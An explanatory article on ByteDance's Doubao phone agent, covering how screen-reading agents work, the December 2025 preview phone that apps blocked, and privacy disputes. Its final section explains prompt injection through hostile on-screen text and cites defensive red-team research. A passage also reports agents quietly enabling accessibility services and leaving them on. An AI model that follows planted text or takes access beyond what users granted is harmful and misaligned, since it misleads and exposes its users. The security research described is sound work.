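# ByteDance's Doubao phone agent: the consumer launch of September 2026

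## How an AI agent operates a phone

Doubao Phone Assistant is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps toward a goal as well as answering questions. It is built into a phone's operating system and can open and use other companies' apps for the phone's owner. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released the consumer version on 14 September 2026. Two days later it went on sale on the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. An earlier preview phone came out in December 2025, and major apps blocked its agent within days.

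Besides the phone, the Doubao name covers ByteDance's AI assistant, which is China's most used AI app, and the family of models behind it. The app had 159 million monthly users in October 2025. The analytics firm QuestMobile counted 382 million in June 2026 (钛媒体, *iPhone的生态位，被豆包手机抢了吗？*) and 419 million in September (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). Its nearest rivals, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, shrank over those three months to 158 million and 123 million. Other firms count differently, and *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) gives Doubao 528 million users for June because its figure includes the website as well as the app. Although Doubao gained users, the average user opened it 72 times in September, 6.1% less than a quarter earlier (凤凰网, 2026, *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用*).

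Nearly all of these people have Doubao as an ordinary app, which can't control the other apps on the phone. The Phone Assistant can, and most of what happened to it later resulted from how it got that ability.

### The loop

Most apps offer one way in, a screen with buttons on it, made for a person. A GUI agent (GUI means graphical user interface) uses that same way in. It reads the screen and taps, swipes and types as a person would. ByteDance has published a good deal about how to build one. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, describe a model from ByteDance and Tsinghua University whose only view of the device is a screenshot. It works in a loop:

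1. Software on the device captures the screen as an image.
2. The model receives the image, the user's instruction and a record of the earlier steps.
3. The model writes a short "thought" about where the task stands, then one action, such as a click at a given point.
4. Software turns that line of text into a simulated tap, a touch event with no finger behind it.
5. The app responds, and the loop starts again with a fresh screenshot.
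6. The loop ends when the model outputs Finished(), or CallUser(), which hands the device back to its owner for something like a login.

Qin and colleagues express this as a probability. In simplified notation, the model at step *n* draws a thought *t* and an action *a* from

$$(t_n, a_n) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid I, H_n, S_n)$$

where *I* is the user's instruction, *H* the record of earlier thoughts and actions, and *S* the recent screenshots, including the current one. The model keeps every past thought and action, because text is cheap, but only the last *N* screenshots, because images quickly fill the amount of input it can take. This has a practical consequence. If the agent compares prices in three shopping apps, the price in the first app survives only if the model wrote it down in a thought before the picture dropped out of view.

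On a phone, UI-TARS has only eleven actions: click, drag, scroll, type, wait, long press, the back, home and enter buttons, and the two that end the loop. The model gives the position of a click relative to the size of the screen, so the same output works on different phones. *ProBench* (2025), a test of GUI agents, prints the instructions it gave to a later version, UI-TARS-1.5. The model had to give one "Thought" and one "Action" at a time, choosing from just six actions that did not include CallUser(). If a developer leaves out the option to ask the user, the model has no defined way to stop at a payment page and wait. Alibaba's MAI-UI team included this option in its own agent. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an action called ask_user, which lets the model request missing details or get confirmation before a payment. That agent can also save time by outputting several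 actions at once when it doesn't need to look at the screen between them.

To train a model to do this, Qin and colleagues started from Qwen-2-VL, an open model from Alibaba that takes in images and text, and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens (the fragments of text and image that a model processes). To teach it to read screens, the team collected screenshots along with the type, position and text of every element on them, and had the model describe single buttons, caption whole screens and identify changes between one screenshot and the next. It learned to act from recordings of people completing tasks. The roughly 145,000 phone recordings, which averaged 9.6 steps, came from public data sets because the team's own annotators worked on PCs. Six million filtered tutorials supplied examples of reasoning. Finally, the team ran the model on hundreds of virtual machines and kept its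 good attempts for the next round of training. Annotators also marked its mistakes and wrote out the right step or a way to recover.

The successor relies more on practice. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts whole tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Training used several thousand cloud virtual machines, some running Android. The report notes that public training material on Chinese-language apps was scarce, so the team recorded people explaining their reasoning as they worked. Both reports predate the first Doubao phone. They document ByteDance's method but don't establish which model drives the Phone Assistant or whether that model runs on the handset.

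### How often the loop succeeds

Phone agents are usually tested on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone that automatically checks whether the phone ended up in the right state. UI-TARS completed 46.6% of the tasks in January 2025, and UI-TARS-2 completed 73.3% in September 2025. In July 2026, the Hy Vision Team reported 82.6% for *HyMobileAgent* (2026), a small model meant for phones.

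Published scores on this test are likely to be too high, though. *AndroidFlux* (2026) retested several agents under the same conditions. One with a published score of 97.4% scored 71.6%, and the highest score was 81.9%.

Agents also tend to score lower on real phones than on simulated ones. HyMobileAgent dropped from 82.6% in simulation to 42% on its makers' own test on real devices, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, one of the models behind Doubao, dropped from 71.5% to 44.7%. Alibaba's team got much higher scores on real phones. They wrote 409 everyday tasks for 104 apps and ran them on live phones with real accounts in China. ByteDance's newer Seed 2.1 Pro completed 88.7% of the tasks, and Alibaba's own agent completed 92.2%.

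Part of that gap must come from the newer model and the different tasks, but the scoring also matters. Alibaba's team excluded every run that failed because of an external problem, such as an expired login, a network failure or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep bots out. This is a fair way to compare models but a poor guide to what a buyer will get, since a CAPTCHA is one of the ways an app responds to signs of automated tapping. The 88.7% is best read as the success rate once the app has given the agent access.

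The agent is also more likely to fail at longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete a ten-step task 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Alibaba's team demonstrates a 27-step task in which the agent looks up an address in a map app, finds a popular café nearby in a review app and checks a social network for what to order. At the same accuracy per step, the agent would complete that task only 58% of the time. This is why so much effort goes into training these models to notice mistakes and go back.

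### Why the phone's maker has to help

Android normally forbids steps 1 and 4 of the loop, capturing the screen and injecting the touch. It runs each app as if it were a separate user of the device, with its own storage and process. One app cannot read another's files, watch its screen or press its buttons. If it could, a free torch app could open the owner's banking app and transfer money out.

Researchers get around this with the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that lets a computer send commands to a real or simulated phone. Both ByteDance's and Alibaba's training systems use it. A company can't expect phone buyers to set that up, so a consumer product needs the permission to come from the operating system.

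The most important permission is INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send touches and key presses to any app. Android grants it only to software signed with the phone maker's private key, so neither users nor app stores can grant it. The first Doubao phone used this permission, as 吕 (2026) explained in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行* for the business news outlet Yicai, and Android treats an app that has it as part of the operating system rather than as third-party software. This is what "system-level" means in practice, and it is why ByteDance, which does not make phones, needs a partner that does. Scientific American's *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived* described the preview phone's assistant as able to see what was on the screen and use the apps.

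Ordinary apps have a weaker alternative in Android's accessibility services, which Google created for screen readers and other aids for people who cannot easily see or touch a screen. Any developer can write one, and it works once the user turns it on in the settings. It then receives a structured list of what is on the screen, such as a button with its label and position, and can press things and make gestures. A company without a phone maker's backing could build a GUI agent this way.

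An agent that relied on Android's accessibility services to list the elements on screen would be less reliable. An app can check which accessibility services are running and refuse to work alongside them. It can also leave its buttons unlabeled, which makes the list nearly useless. Even a good list differs in meaning between phone makers and Android versions, according to *HyMobileAgent*. An agent that takes its own screenshots and makes its own touches doesn't need the list or the accessibility services.

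But the maker's key only secures Android's permission. The app's company can still see through its servers how the account behaves. Its automatic checks for bots, fraud and stolen accounts, called risk control, can log a user out when the tapping looks suspicious, even if the agent has INJECT_EVENTS.

### Three ways to book a car

钛媒体 lists three ways the Phone Assistant can carry out a task: connecting directly to certain services, tapping on the screen (which the consumer version keeps as a beta feature), and cooperating through MCP, A2A or a company's official interface. The differences are easiest to see with a single request, such as "book me a car to the office".

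The agent operates apps through simulated taps. To order a ride to the office, it opens a ride app, finds the destination box, types the address, closes a pop-up advert, picks a type of car and presses the order button, with each step taking one pass through the loop.

Operating an app through its screen technically requires only the consent of the user and the phone's maker. The ride company doesn't have to know, though it can block the agent once it notices, and apps can now refuse in advance through ByteDance's SAEP protocol. This kind of agent also handles app redesigns better than older automation did. *HyMobileAgent* points out that scripts that look for a button by its internal name break with every cosmetic update. A model that looks at the screen image can usually find the button in its new place. It has more trouble when the process gains a new step, or when a button looks the same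 but does something else, and it may then carry on and book the wrong thing. This method could work with any app that has a screen, which is far more apps than any other method can reach.

An agent can operate a phone by sending commands instead of reading the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), an agent that used typed commands completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, about as many as UI-TARS-2, which works from images of the screen. App developers can also provide a service interface, or API, which lets software use an app's functions without the screen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way for agents to find and use these functions.

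The ride company would run a server that offers tools, such as one that estimates a fare and one that orders a car. Each tool has a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The agent's software fetches the tool list, the model picks a tool and fills in the pickup point and destination, and the server returns a price or an order number. UI-TARS-2's possible actions already included MCP calls, along with clicking and typing.

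This method works only with companies that have signed up. The ride company must build the server and give Doubao access, and the user must link an account. Redesigning the app's screens doesn't affect this method. If the company renames a tool or requires an extra input, the model can often adjust by reading the new description, but if the company withdraws access, Doubao can no longer use the method with that company.

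The consumer version does have a ride-hailing partner, Caocao, and 吕 tried the service. The user logs in to Caocao inside Doubao and turns on password-free payment. The user can then request a ride by voice, and Doubao plans the trip and places the order once the user has chosen a type of car. A GUI agent with a CallUser() action can stop at the payment page each time, but here the user consents once, in advance, to payment for future rides.

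**A request to the ride company's own agent, through A2A.** Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, is a standard for how one agent asks another to do something. The ride company's agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to sign in. Doubao would send that agent a request for a car to come to a given address now, and the agent would open a task and report on its progress. If the agent needs to know which gate to use for the pickup, it marks the task as waiting for input, and Doubao asks the user.

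A2A differs from MCP in who does the planning. With MCP, Doubao's model receives the fares and chooses among them. With A2A, the ride company's agent works out how to meet the request and decides which offers to send back, so the company controls what it shows and can favor its more expensive cars. The company must consent to more than with MCP, because it has to run its own agent and accept orders from someone else's. In return, it can rebuild its app and the systems behind it without affecting Doubao. The remaining risk is that the two models misinterpret each other's messages. A2A probably reaches the fewest companies of the three routes, since each company needs a working agent first.

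So the most reliable routes need the most agreement from other companies, which ByteDance cannot get by improving its model. The state broadcaster's CCTV News drew much the same contrast in October 2026, in a piece that 华龙网 published as *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026). It said that reading the screen works almost anywhere but runs into the apps' defences, while agreed interfaces make clear who is responsible but take long commercial negotiations. At launch, the only outside services 钛媒体 could name as connected were Caocao and maps.

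## December 2025: the preview phone and the apps that blocked it

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance released a technical preview of Doubao Phone Assistant, and ZTE began selling the only phone that ran it, the Nubia M153. This first version operated apps through the screen, so it needed nothing from the companies that made them. ByteDance had earlier denied rumours that it was developing a phone with ZTE (Li and Lv, 2025, *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*).

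The M153 cost 3,499 yuan, about $495. It came in one version, with 16 GB of memory, 512 GB of storage and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite chip (TechNode, 2025). The two companies sold the M153 as an engineering prototype, though it had the hardware of an expensive phone. They warned that they could not guarantee "the functional completeness of a mature mobile product" and promised software updates every two weeks until March 2026, according to Sun (2025), in *ByteDance Joins Hands with ZTE to Integrate Doubao AI Agent into Smartphones*. Li and Lv describe the intended buyers as developers and people in the industry.

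Owners of the preview phone signed in with a Doubao account instead of a phone maker's account and recorded the wake phrase "Doubao Doubao" during setup, as the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报 explained in *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). Qi Yingnan, head of China research at the analyst firm Counterpoint, told reporters that ZTE had developed the underlying operating system and ByteDance the part users interact with.

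### What the assistant could do

The owner could call up the assistant by voice, with a button on the side of the phone or through ByteDance's Ola Friend earbuds. It appeared over whatever app was open. In the launch video, it identified a product from a picture, searched for it in four shopping apps and selected the cheapest offer. It could also apply coupons and place the order, although ByteDance said the user would have to confirm the payment by hand, according to *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (Guan, 2025).

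Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) lists eight apps that the assistant operated in the official demonstration. Two were ByteDance's own, the video app Douyin and the office software Feishu. Six belonged to other companies: the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the review and lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu, and the travel agency Trip.com. The demonstration also included restaurant bookings.

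WeChat is not on that list, but China Daily (2025) reported that owners could have the assistant reply to WeChat messages or play the small games inside the app. WeChat was the most sensitive app the assistant could operate, because it belongs to ByteDance's rival Tencent and people in China use it for messaging, payments, bookings and shopping.

According to Scientific American, the assistant could store details on the phone when its memory feature was on, and later answer questions such as which seat the owner had on last week's train. ByteDance was working on a "Pro" mode that would call system tools directly instead of simulating clicks. In ByteDance's example of a trip to Paris, the assistant put the user's saved restaurants on a map, checked museum exhibitions, booked tickets and collected everything in a memo.

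Sun reports that one price comparison by the assistant took three minutes and 12 seconds and missed multi-buy offers and rebates for certain payment methods. The wait is tolerable if the owner doesn't have to do the tapping. Missing the discounts is worse, because the lowest price the assistant finds may not be the lowest the shopper could pay. ByteDance acknowledged that the assistant would not complete every task and attributed this to the unpredictability of large language models.

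### Sales and resale

ZTE sold out of the first batch within a day, according to Xiao's *ByteDance tests AI phone OS ambitions with Doubao assistant on ZTE prototype* and Feng's *ByteDance-powered AI phone sparks online rush*. The batch was small. A Nubia manager declined to give Li and Lv any delivery estimate, and the usual figure of about 30,000 phones comes from industry sources, according to Gizmochina. ZTE's shares rose 10% on the day of the launch, but The Express Tribune's *ByteDance rolls out AI voice assistant for Chinese smartphones* attributes part of the rise to 5G contracts ZTE had won in Vietnam.

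Reports of the resale price differ widely. Xiao found phones on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu at 700 to 1,500 yuan above the official price, and TechNode saw unopened ones there for up to 4,999 yuan on 3 December. Two days later, Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) put scalpers' asking price at nearly 7,000 yuan. Xiong's *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal* gave a price of 7,999 yuan and reported that some owners rented out their phones for 600 yuan a day. City News Service's *Doubao AI Phone Becomes Unexpected Hit in China* (2025) found most listings between 4,000 and 4,999 yuan and rentals at around 100 yuan a day, but also reported quotes above 36,000 yuan, more than ten times the official price.

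Most of these are asking prices, which sellers can set as high as they like, so the 36,000 yuan figure is weak evidence of what buyers paid. In nearly all the other reports, the premium was between 500 and 4,500 yuan. Even 500 yuan is unusual for a phone whose makers had warned that it was unfinished.

### Why ByteDance did not make its own phone

ByteDance had tried making phones before. In 2019 it bought part of Smartisan, a struggling Chinese brand, and released two models that did badly. It later moved the phone team into its education department to make gadgets for students, as Sun recounts.

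This time ByteDance said it had no plans for a phone of its own and was talking to several manufacturers about "ecosystem cooperation". Each maker would keep its brand and hardware, and ByteDance would supply the assistant. An agreement with a large manufacturer could put Doubao on phones that people were going to buy anyway, whereas a ByteDance phone would have reached only its own buyers. According to QuestMobile figures cited by Guan, the assistants built by China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users in September 2025, compared with 287 million for stand-alone AI apps.

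The M153 was the first test of this arrangement. Doubao's team defined the assistant and how people would use it, and Nubia developed the hardware. In an interview with Li and Lv, an unnamed phone manufacturer compared this to Huawei supplying smart-vehicle technology to carmakers. Caixin traces the whole project to the Doubao team and describes ZTE's role as mainly manufacturing.

ZTE had little to lose by accepting that role. Its share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5% by 2019, and some data firms leave Nubia out of their statistics because it ships so few phones. Ni Fei, who runs ZTE's phone business, likened the partnership to the iPhone with ChatGPT or Samsung with Google's Gemini. The iPhone comparison is generous, because Apple had let ChatGPT answer questions on its phones but had not let OpenAI operate other companies' apps.

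ByteDance approached several of the larger phone makers, but most declined to give the assistant the deep access it requires, citing competition and data security, according to Caixin. They were more willing to buy a model than to hand over control. Jiang Yuchen, who leads smart product development for Oppo's phone software, said that Oppo preferred to design its own AI interaction but was open to working with other companies on models. StepFun, a startup that sells models to phone makers including Honor and Oppo, has benefited from this preference because phone makers have less reason to fear it as a competitor.

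Control of the system is so valuable because people usually ask for a result without naming an app. In Wallstreetcn's example, a user asks for a ride to school, and the software has to choose the ride company. If Doubao controlled Xiaomi's phones, ByteDance would make that choice for Xiaomi's customers, and over time it could also learn more about their habits than Xiaomi did. *What If ByteDance's Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?* (Ma, 2025) imagines a similar phone from Tencent and argues that Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo would be very unlikely to give Tencent control of their systems, because each has its own software and services business and would not willingly become a contract manufacturer for another company. The same reasoning applies to a partnership with ByteDance.

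The large makers were also in a position to refuse. The top six held over 90% of the Chinese market, according to a Goldman Sachs report summarised by Wallstreetcn, and several already had their own assistants. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, pointed out that manufacturers could restrict or slow Doubao whenever they wanted because they hold the system permissions. So ByteDance started with a partner that needed the attention. A successful M153 might have persuaded the others, much as Huawei used its first cars with partners to win over carmakers that had been reluctant to buy its driving technology.

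### The first week

On the evening of Tuesday 2 December, owners of the M153 began reporting online that WeChat logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it, and that some could not log back in. The error message cited an abnormality in the "login environment", according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025).

Someone at WeChat told reporters that WeChat had taken no special action and that the phone had possibly run into existing security risk controls.

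On the evening of Wednesday 3 December, ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. It told users that blocked accounts were gradually regaining access and advised them to wait before trying again. In the same statement, it denied any hacking. It acknowledged that the assistant used the system-level permission INJECT_EVENTS, but said it did so only with the user's explicit consent. It said AI assistants across the industry needed either this permission or the similar accessibility permission to work across apps. The team also said that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance would not keep the screen's contents in the cloud or train models on them.

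These two accounts are compatible, because an automatic system at Tencent could have reacted to an assistant that its user had properly authorised. But many observers thought the logouts were a deliberate countermeasure, and Tencent's record gives that view some support. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a feature of the Honor Magic phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations. In 2020 it blocked links from office apps made by Alibaba and ByteDance. Caixin mentions both cases, and Tencent cited privacy in each.

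But Tencent was also cautious about other companies' assistants. Xiaomi's could operate most major apps, again except WeChat, according to the Goldman Sachs report. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes reports from WeChat users, a few weeks before the M153 came out, that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls. WeChat's terms of service already prohibited "performing automated operations" through software that Tencent had not authorised. The evidence is weak, but a general rule that Tencent had chosen long before seems at least as likely as a special measure against Doubao. In that case, the claim of "no special action" would be true, although Tencent's policy would still have excluded Doubao.

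By Thursday 4 December the problem had spread beyond WeChat. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed warnings to turn the assistant off before continuing. 重庆商报 also lists China Merchants Bank among the banks whose apps would not run while something was recording the screen. On Taobao, owners repeatedly had to prove they were human, and the app sometimes crashed or logged them out. Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, also restricted the assistant, according to Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*. Sacks, writing three months later, says Taobao and Alipay acted first and WeChat followed, but reports from that week put WeChat first.

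On Friday 5 December, ByteDance announced limits in three areas:

- **Finance:** it took the assistant's ability to operate banking and online payment apps offline for the time being.
- **Games:** it suspended the assistant in certain competitive games, to keep them fair.
- **Rewards:** it restricted automated tasks that collect points or other incentives, which apps offer in order to attract active human users.

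ByteDance called these adjustments prudent and said it would talk to all parties about clearer and more predictable rules. It also asked the industry not to deny users' legitimate use of AI with a one-size-fits-all approach.

Apps kept blocking the phone after the announcement. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that on Saturday 6 December, several Alibaba apps, including Taobao, the marketplace Xianyu and the ticket seller Damai, refused logins from the M153 even when the owner opened them by hand. Tencent's game Honor of Kings could apparently detect attempts at AI control, and players had to start it themselves.

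Alibaba's apps refused logins even when owners tapped the screen themselves, so simulated taps in those sessions can't have been the reason. Alibaba's systems must have reacted to something about the phone or to the account's earlier activity. That doesn't prove that anyone at Alibaba wrote a rule for the M153, since an automatic system can also learn to flag a device. Besides losing the assistant, owners could no longer use some ordinary apps on the phone at all.

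### Why risk control reacts to an authorised agent

An app's risk control has to use indirect evidence to judge whether the person using an account is its owner, because it can't detect who is holding the phone. It can check which device the account is using, whether the system software looks normal, how the account is behaving and whether something is recording the screen.

The M153 looked suspicious on nearly all of these. It was a new model with unfamiliar system software, its first owners had just moved their accounts to it, and software was producing touches and capturing the screen. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they resemble two things that risk control is meant to catch.

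An assistant that reads interfaces and simulates taps leaves patterns that platforms interpret as bot activity, according to Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Wallstreetcn compares the Doubao assistant's behaviour to the tools that spammers use to create accounts in bulk and post advertisements automatically.

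The other is a stolen account. A criminal who has taken over a phone remotely can also read the screen and press buttons in the owner's banking app. Banks are similarly wary of screen recording and screen sharing, which fraudsters use to watch victims enter passwords. Sacks writes that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the user's.

The company behind an app never receives the user's consent to the agent. The owner of an M153 gave permission to ByteDance on the phone, and ZTE had approved the assistant by signing it as part of the system, but neither step sent a bank anything it could check. The bank could therefore receive the same series of requests whether an authorised agent or a thief had prepared the transfer.

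A bank in this position will tend to block too much, and a small calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious session is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and *c* the cost of wrongly blocking an honest customer. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

Suppose a fraud costs a bank 5,000 yuan and an annoyed customer costs it 50. The bank should then block any session with more than about a 1% chance of fraud. Even if 98 out of 100 such sessions came from honest people with a new kind of phone, blocking them all would save money. Only about 30,000 M153s exist, so the bank would also lose very little business by blocking honest customers. These numbers are invented, but fraud does cost a bank more than an annoyed customer, and the difference is largest where money can leave an account.

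This explanation works well for banks and payment apps. It explains less about games and rewards, where companies object to automation itself. A competitive game is unfair if software plays for one side, and a daily bonus for opening an app is wasted if nobody looks at the app. Proof that the owner had authorised the agent would make no difference in either case. The same is largely true of WeChat, whose terms banned unauthorised automation no matter who had asked for it. For these apps, it is only partly right to call the block a mistake by risk control, since the system may have correctly identified the agent and then applied the company's rule.

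Better identification would therefore have solved only part of ByteDance's problem, because ByteDance also needed the app companies to agree. Zhong Xiaolei, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, drew this conclusion at the time. Zhong recommended that the industry look to open protocols such as MCP and A2A, since the apps' risk controls kept simulated operation from reaching its potential.

### What remained of the M153

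The blocks removed much of the phone's appeal to buyers, and its resale price eventually fell. According to Pandaily's *Price Crash for Doubao AI Phone* (2025), the price on the trading platform Dewu peaked at $907 on 11 December, almost double the official price, and dropped to $681 by 14 December. Pandaily attributes the drop to the restrictions, which by then also covered the coffee chain Luckin's app.

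The timing doesn't fit that explanation neatly. WeChat, Taobao and the banks had all acted by 6 December, but the price kept rising for another five days. Word may have spread slowly, or buyers may have expected the companies to settle. Some of the rise was surely speculation. City News Service also reported a noticeable drop in the premium on the same day that Pandaily gives for the peak. Even after the fall, the phone sold for about 40% more than its official price, although anyone who followed the news knew that it had trouble with the country's main messaging, shopping and payment apps.

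This is good evidence that enthusiasts wanted a phone agent, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because 30,000 phones is a tiny number in China and some went to scalpers. The evidence that the assistant could operate apps is stronger. It operated WeChat for about a day and a half, and for somewhat longer it operated shopping apps whose makers had built nothing for it, though it was slow and missed discounts.

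But ByteDance had also learned that ZTE's permission was little help when an app company objected. Tencent and Alibaba could block the assistant without access to the phone's operating system or the consent of ByteDance, ZTE or the owner. ByteDance's promise on 5 December to work out rules with the app companies reflected this.

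## December 2025 to August 2026: the debate over security, privacy and responsibility

Soon after the M153's release, critics in China called its agent a "burglar" with "god's fingertips". Its defenders attributed the complaints to rivalry. At a forum in Beijing, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", according to Sacks. Sang may well have been right about the motive, but a company can have a selfish reason for pointing out a real danger, so the security questions still need answers.

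### What leaves the phone

The agent needs to see the screen to plan a task, and much of the planning happens in the cloud. An industry expert told the Southern Metropolis Daily that when a task requires planning and reasoning, the phone uploads an image of the screen at every step. An order that takes ten steps therefore sends ByteDance about ten images of whatever is on the screen. If the owner asks the agent to answer a message, the images also include the words of the sender, who may never have agreed to ByteDance's terms.

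Other work stays on the phone. ByteDance described the division in a privacy white paper, which appears in English in Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025). Small models on the handset recognise text in the owner's pictures, pick out names, index data for search and summarise text. The memory feature also runs on the phone unless the handset can't handle the task. In that case, ByteDance uploads the data and promises to delete it immediately after use. Memory stays off until the owner turns it on, and the owner can exclude particular apps, hours or places.

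For requests that do go to the cloud, the white paper sets out a chain of protections:

1. The phone and the server check each other's identity and open an encrypted connection.
2. They agree on a one-time key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the private parts of the request a second time.
3. A pseudonym replaces the owner's account number and the phone's device number.
4. ByteDance's software masks details that directly identify the owner before the request reaches the model.
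5. The model answers, and the system destroys the key and the data.

The encryption protects screenshots from eavesdroppers but not from ByteDance, because the model has to process them in readable form. The pseudonym does little to protect the owner's identity when a screenshot shows their name. Masking is also limited, since an agent that has to message a particular friend must be able to read the friend's name. Users' privacy therefore depends heavily on the deletion of the screenshots afterward.

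On 3 December ByteDance had promised not to store the screen's contents in the cloud or use them to train models. The white paper's commitments are slightly narrower. One passage rules out training on sensitive data altogether, but another rules it out only "by default", so a different setting might allow it. ByteDance also keeps "necessary interaction data" in encrypted form until it expires. These statements are consistent if the company deletes the screenshots and keeps the text of conversations.

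That would also explain a video that alarmed many people in China. Its maker found that a bank balance from the Doubao phone was visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. Sacks describes other owners who repeated the experiment and found card balances, unpaid bills and digital-yuan wallets. If the assistant had mentioned the balance in a conversation that then synchronised across the account, the balance would have appeared on the other devices without anyone storing a screenshot. This explanation is unconfirmed. If it's right, ByteDance kept its promise about screenshots, but the owner's bank balance still passed through its servers.

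A second dispute was about what the assistant can capture. An Android app can mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of ordinary screenshots. Banks do this for the on-screen keyboards customers use to type passwords. Videos circulating in December claimed that the assistant bypassed the mark by using the CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT permission to read images directly from graphics memory. ByteDance denied this in a statement on 13 December, saying that the assistant uses Android's normal screenshot function, respects the secure mark and starts capturing only when the user gives it an instruction. *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (gmt8press, 2025) reproduces the statement in translation.

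A developer's blog post, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, nevertheless lists that permission as the one Doubao uses. Both sides could be correct, because software can hold a permission without using it. But in that case the bank's keyboard stays private because ByteDance's code doesn't capture it, and an update could change that. Without the permission, Android would block the capture. The secure mark also protects only the windows that an app's developer has marked. If a bank marks its keyboard but not the page showing the balance, any screenshot can capture the balance.

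Outsiders can check very little of this. The white paper describes ByteDance's own security team, privacy reviewers and pre-release tests, but cites no independent audit. ByteDance said it was still building remote attestation, which would let outsiders check the cloud side. In remote attestation, a server's processor signs a statement of exactly what code it is running, and the phone verifies the signature before sending anything. According to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), a Science and Technology Daily report, the Beijing internet regulator has the assistant on file, along with Xiaomi's and Samsung's, but a filing doesn't show that officials monitored what happens to the screenshots.

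The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with AI agents and found that the agents switched on Android's accessibility services without telling the user. These services let the agents see card passwords and chat logs. Some agents turned the services off after finishing a task, but others left them on after ordering a car through the ride app Didi. The Doubao assistant doesn't need these services, so it wouldn't have this fault, but the study suggests that the industry's privacy practices were already poor before ByteDance entered the market.

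### Hostile text on the screen

ByteDance's promises cover only its own conduct. They don't protect users if someone else takes control of the agent, which can happen without breaking into the phone.

A language model receives the phone owner's request and the text on the screen as one input, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Anyone who can put words on the screen can therefore try to instruct the agent, an attack called prompt injection. For example, if the owner asks for a cheap hotel near the station, one hotel's description might include a sentence for AI agents claiming that every other hotel nearby has closed. A person would find this odd and scroll on, but an agent might accept the claim as true or treat the sentence as part of its task.

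An agent with system-level access is a better target for attackers than a chatbot. It can use every app in which the owner has an account, so a message or review it reads in one app can lead it to do something in another. Almost anyone can post a review or send a stranger a message.

Researchers have built tools to find this weakness before attackers do. *MobileProbe* (2026) tests phone agents with hostile content that takes account of the steps the agent has already taken in a task. The team worked on virtual Android devices with no real accounts, told the agents' developers about the weaknesses before publishing and kept the attack texts private.

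Adapting the attack matters because a real attacker can try again. If each hostile text independently has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a higher chance than that.

ByteDance does have such a filter. Its white paper describes a cloud service that checks the models' inputs and outputs for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and actions that stray from what the user meant. The owner must also give a second confirmation for actions that involve privacy settings, financial transactions, control of the device, legal matters or health data, and for anything risky that can't be undone. This list doesn't obviously include choosing one hotel over another or sending a friend a misleading message.

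Confirmation also works only if something recognises that a step is risky. If the model makes that judgement, the evidence from before the launch was discouraging. *Mind the Third Eye!* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well smartphone agents notice that they are handling private information, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 67%. Agents did better when the information was more sensitive. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the score better reflects what ByteDance could rely on in December 2025 than what phones can do now.

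None of these results shows how often attacks succeed on the Doubao phone, and MobileProbe used no real phones. The closest work is a security analysis by Zou and colleagues, which *ActReal* (2026) summarises. They used Doubao Phone Assistant as their example of an agent built into the system, and looked for risks in how such an agent establishes its identity and deals with the outside world. ActReal also cites a study of nine mobile agents that found eleven classes of attack surface across the model's reasoning, its handling of the screen and the execution of its actions. Studies like these are good at finding where an attack could get in, but measuring how often attacks succeed on a phone that people can buy requires testing them on that phone.

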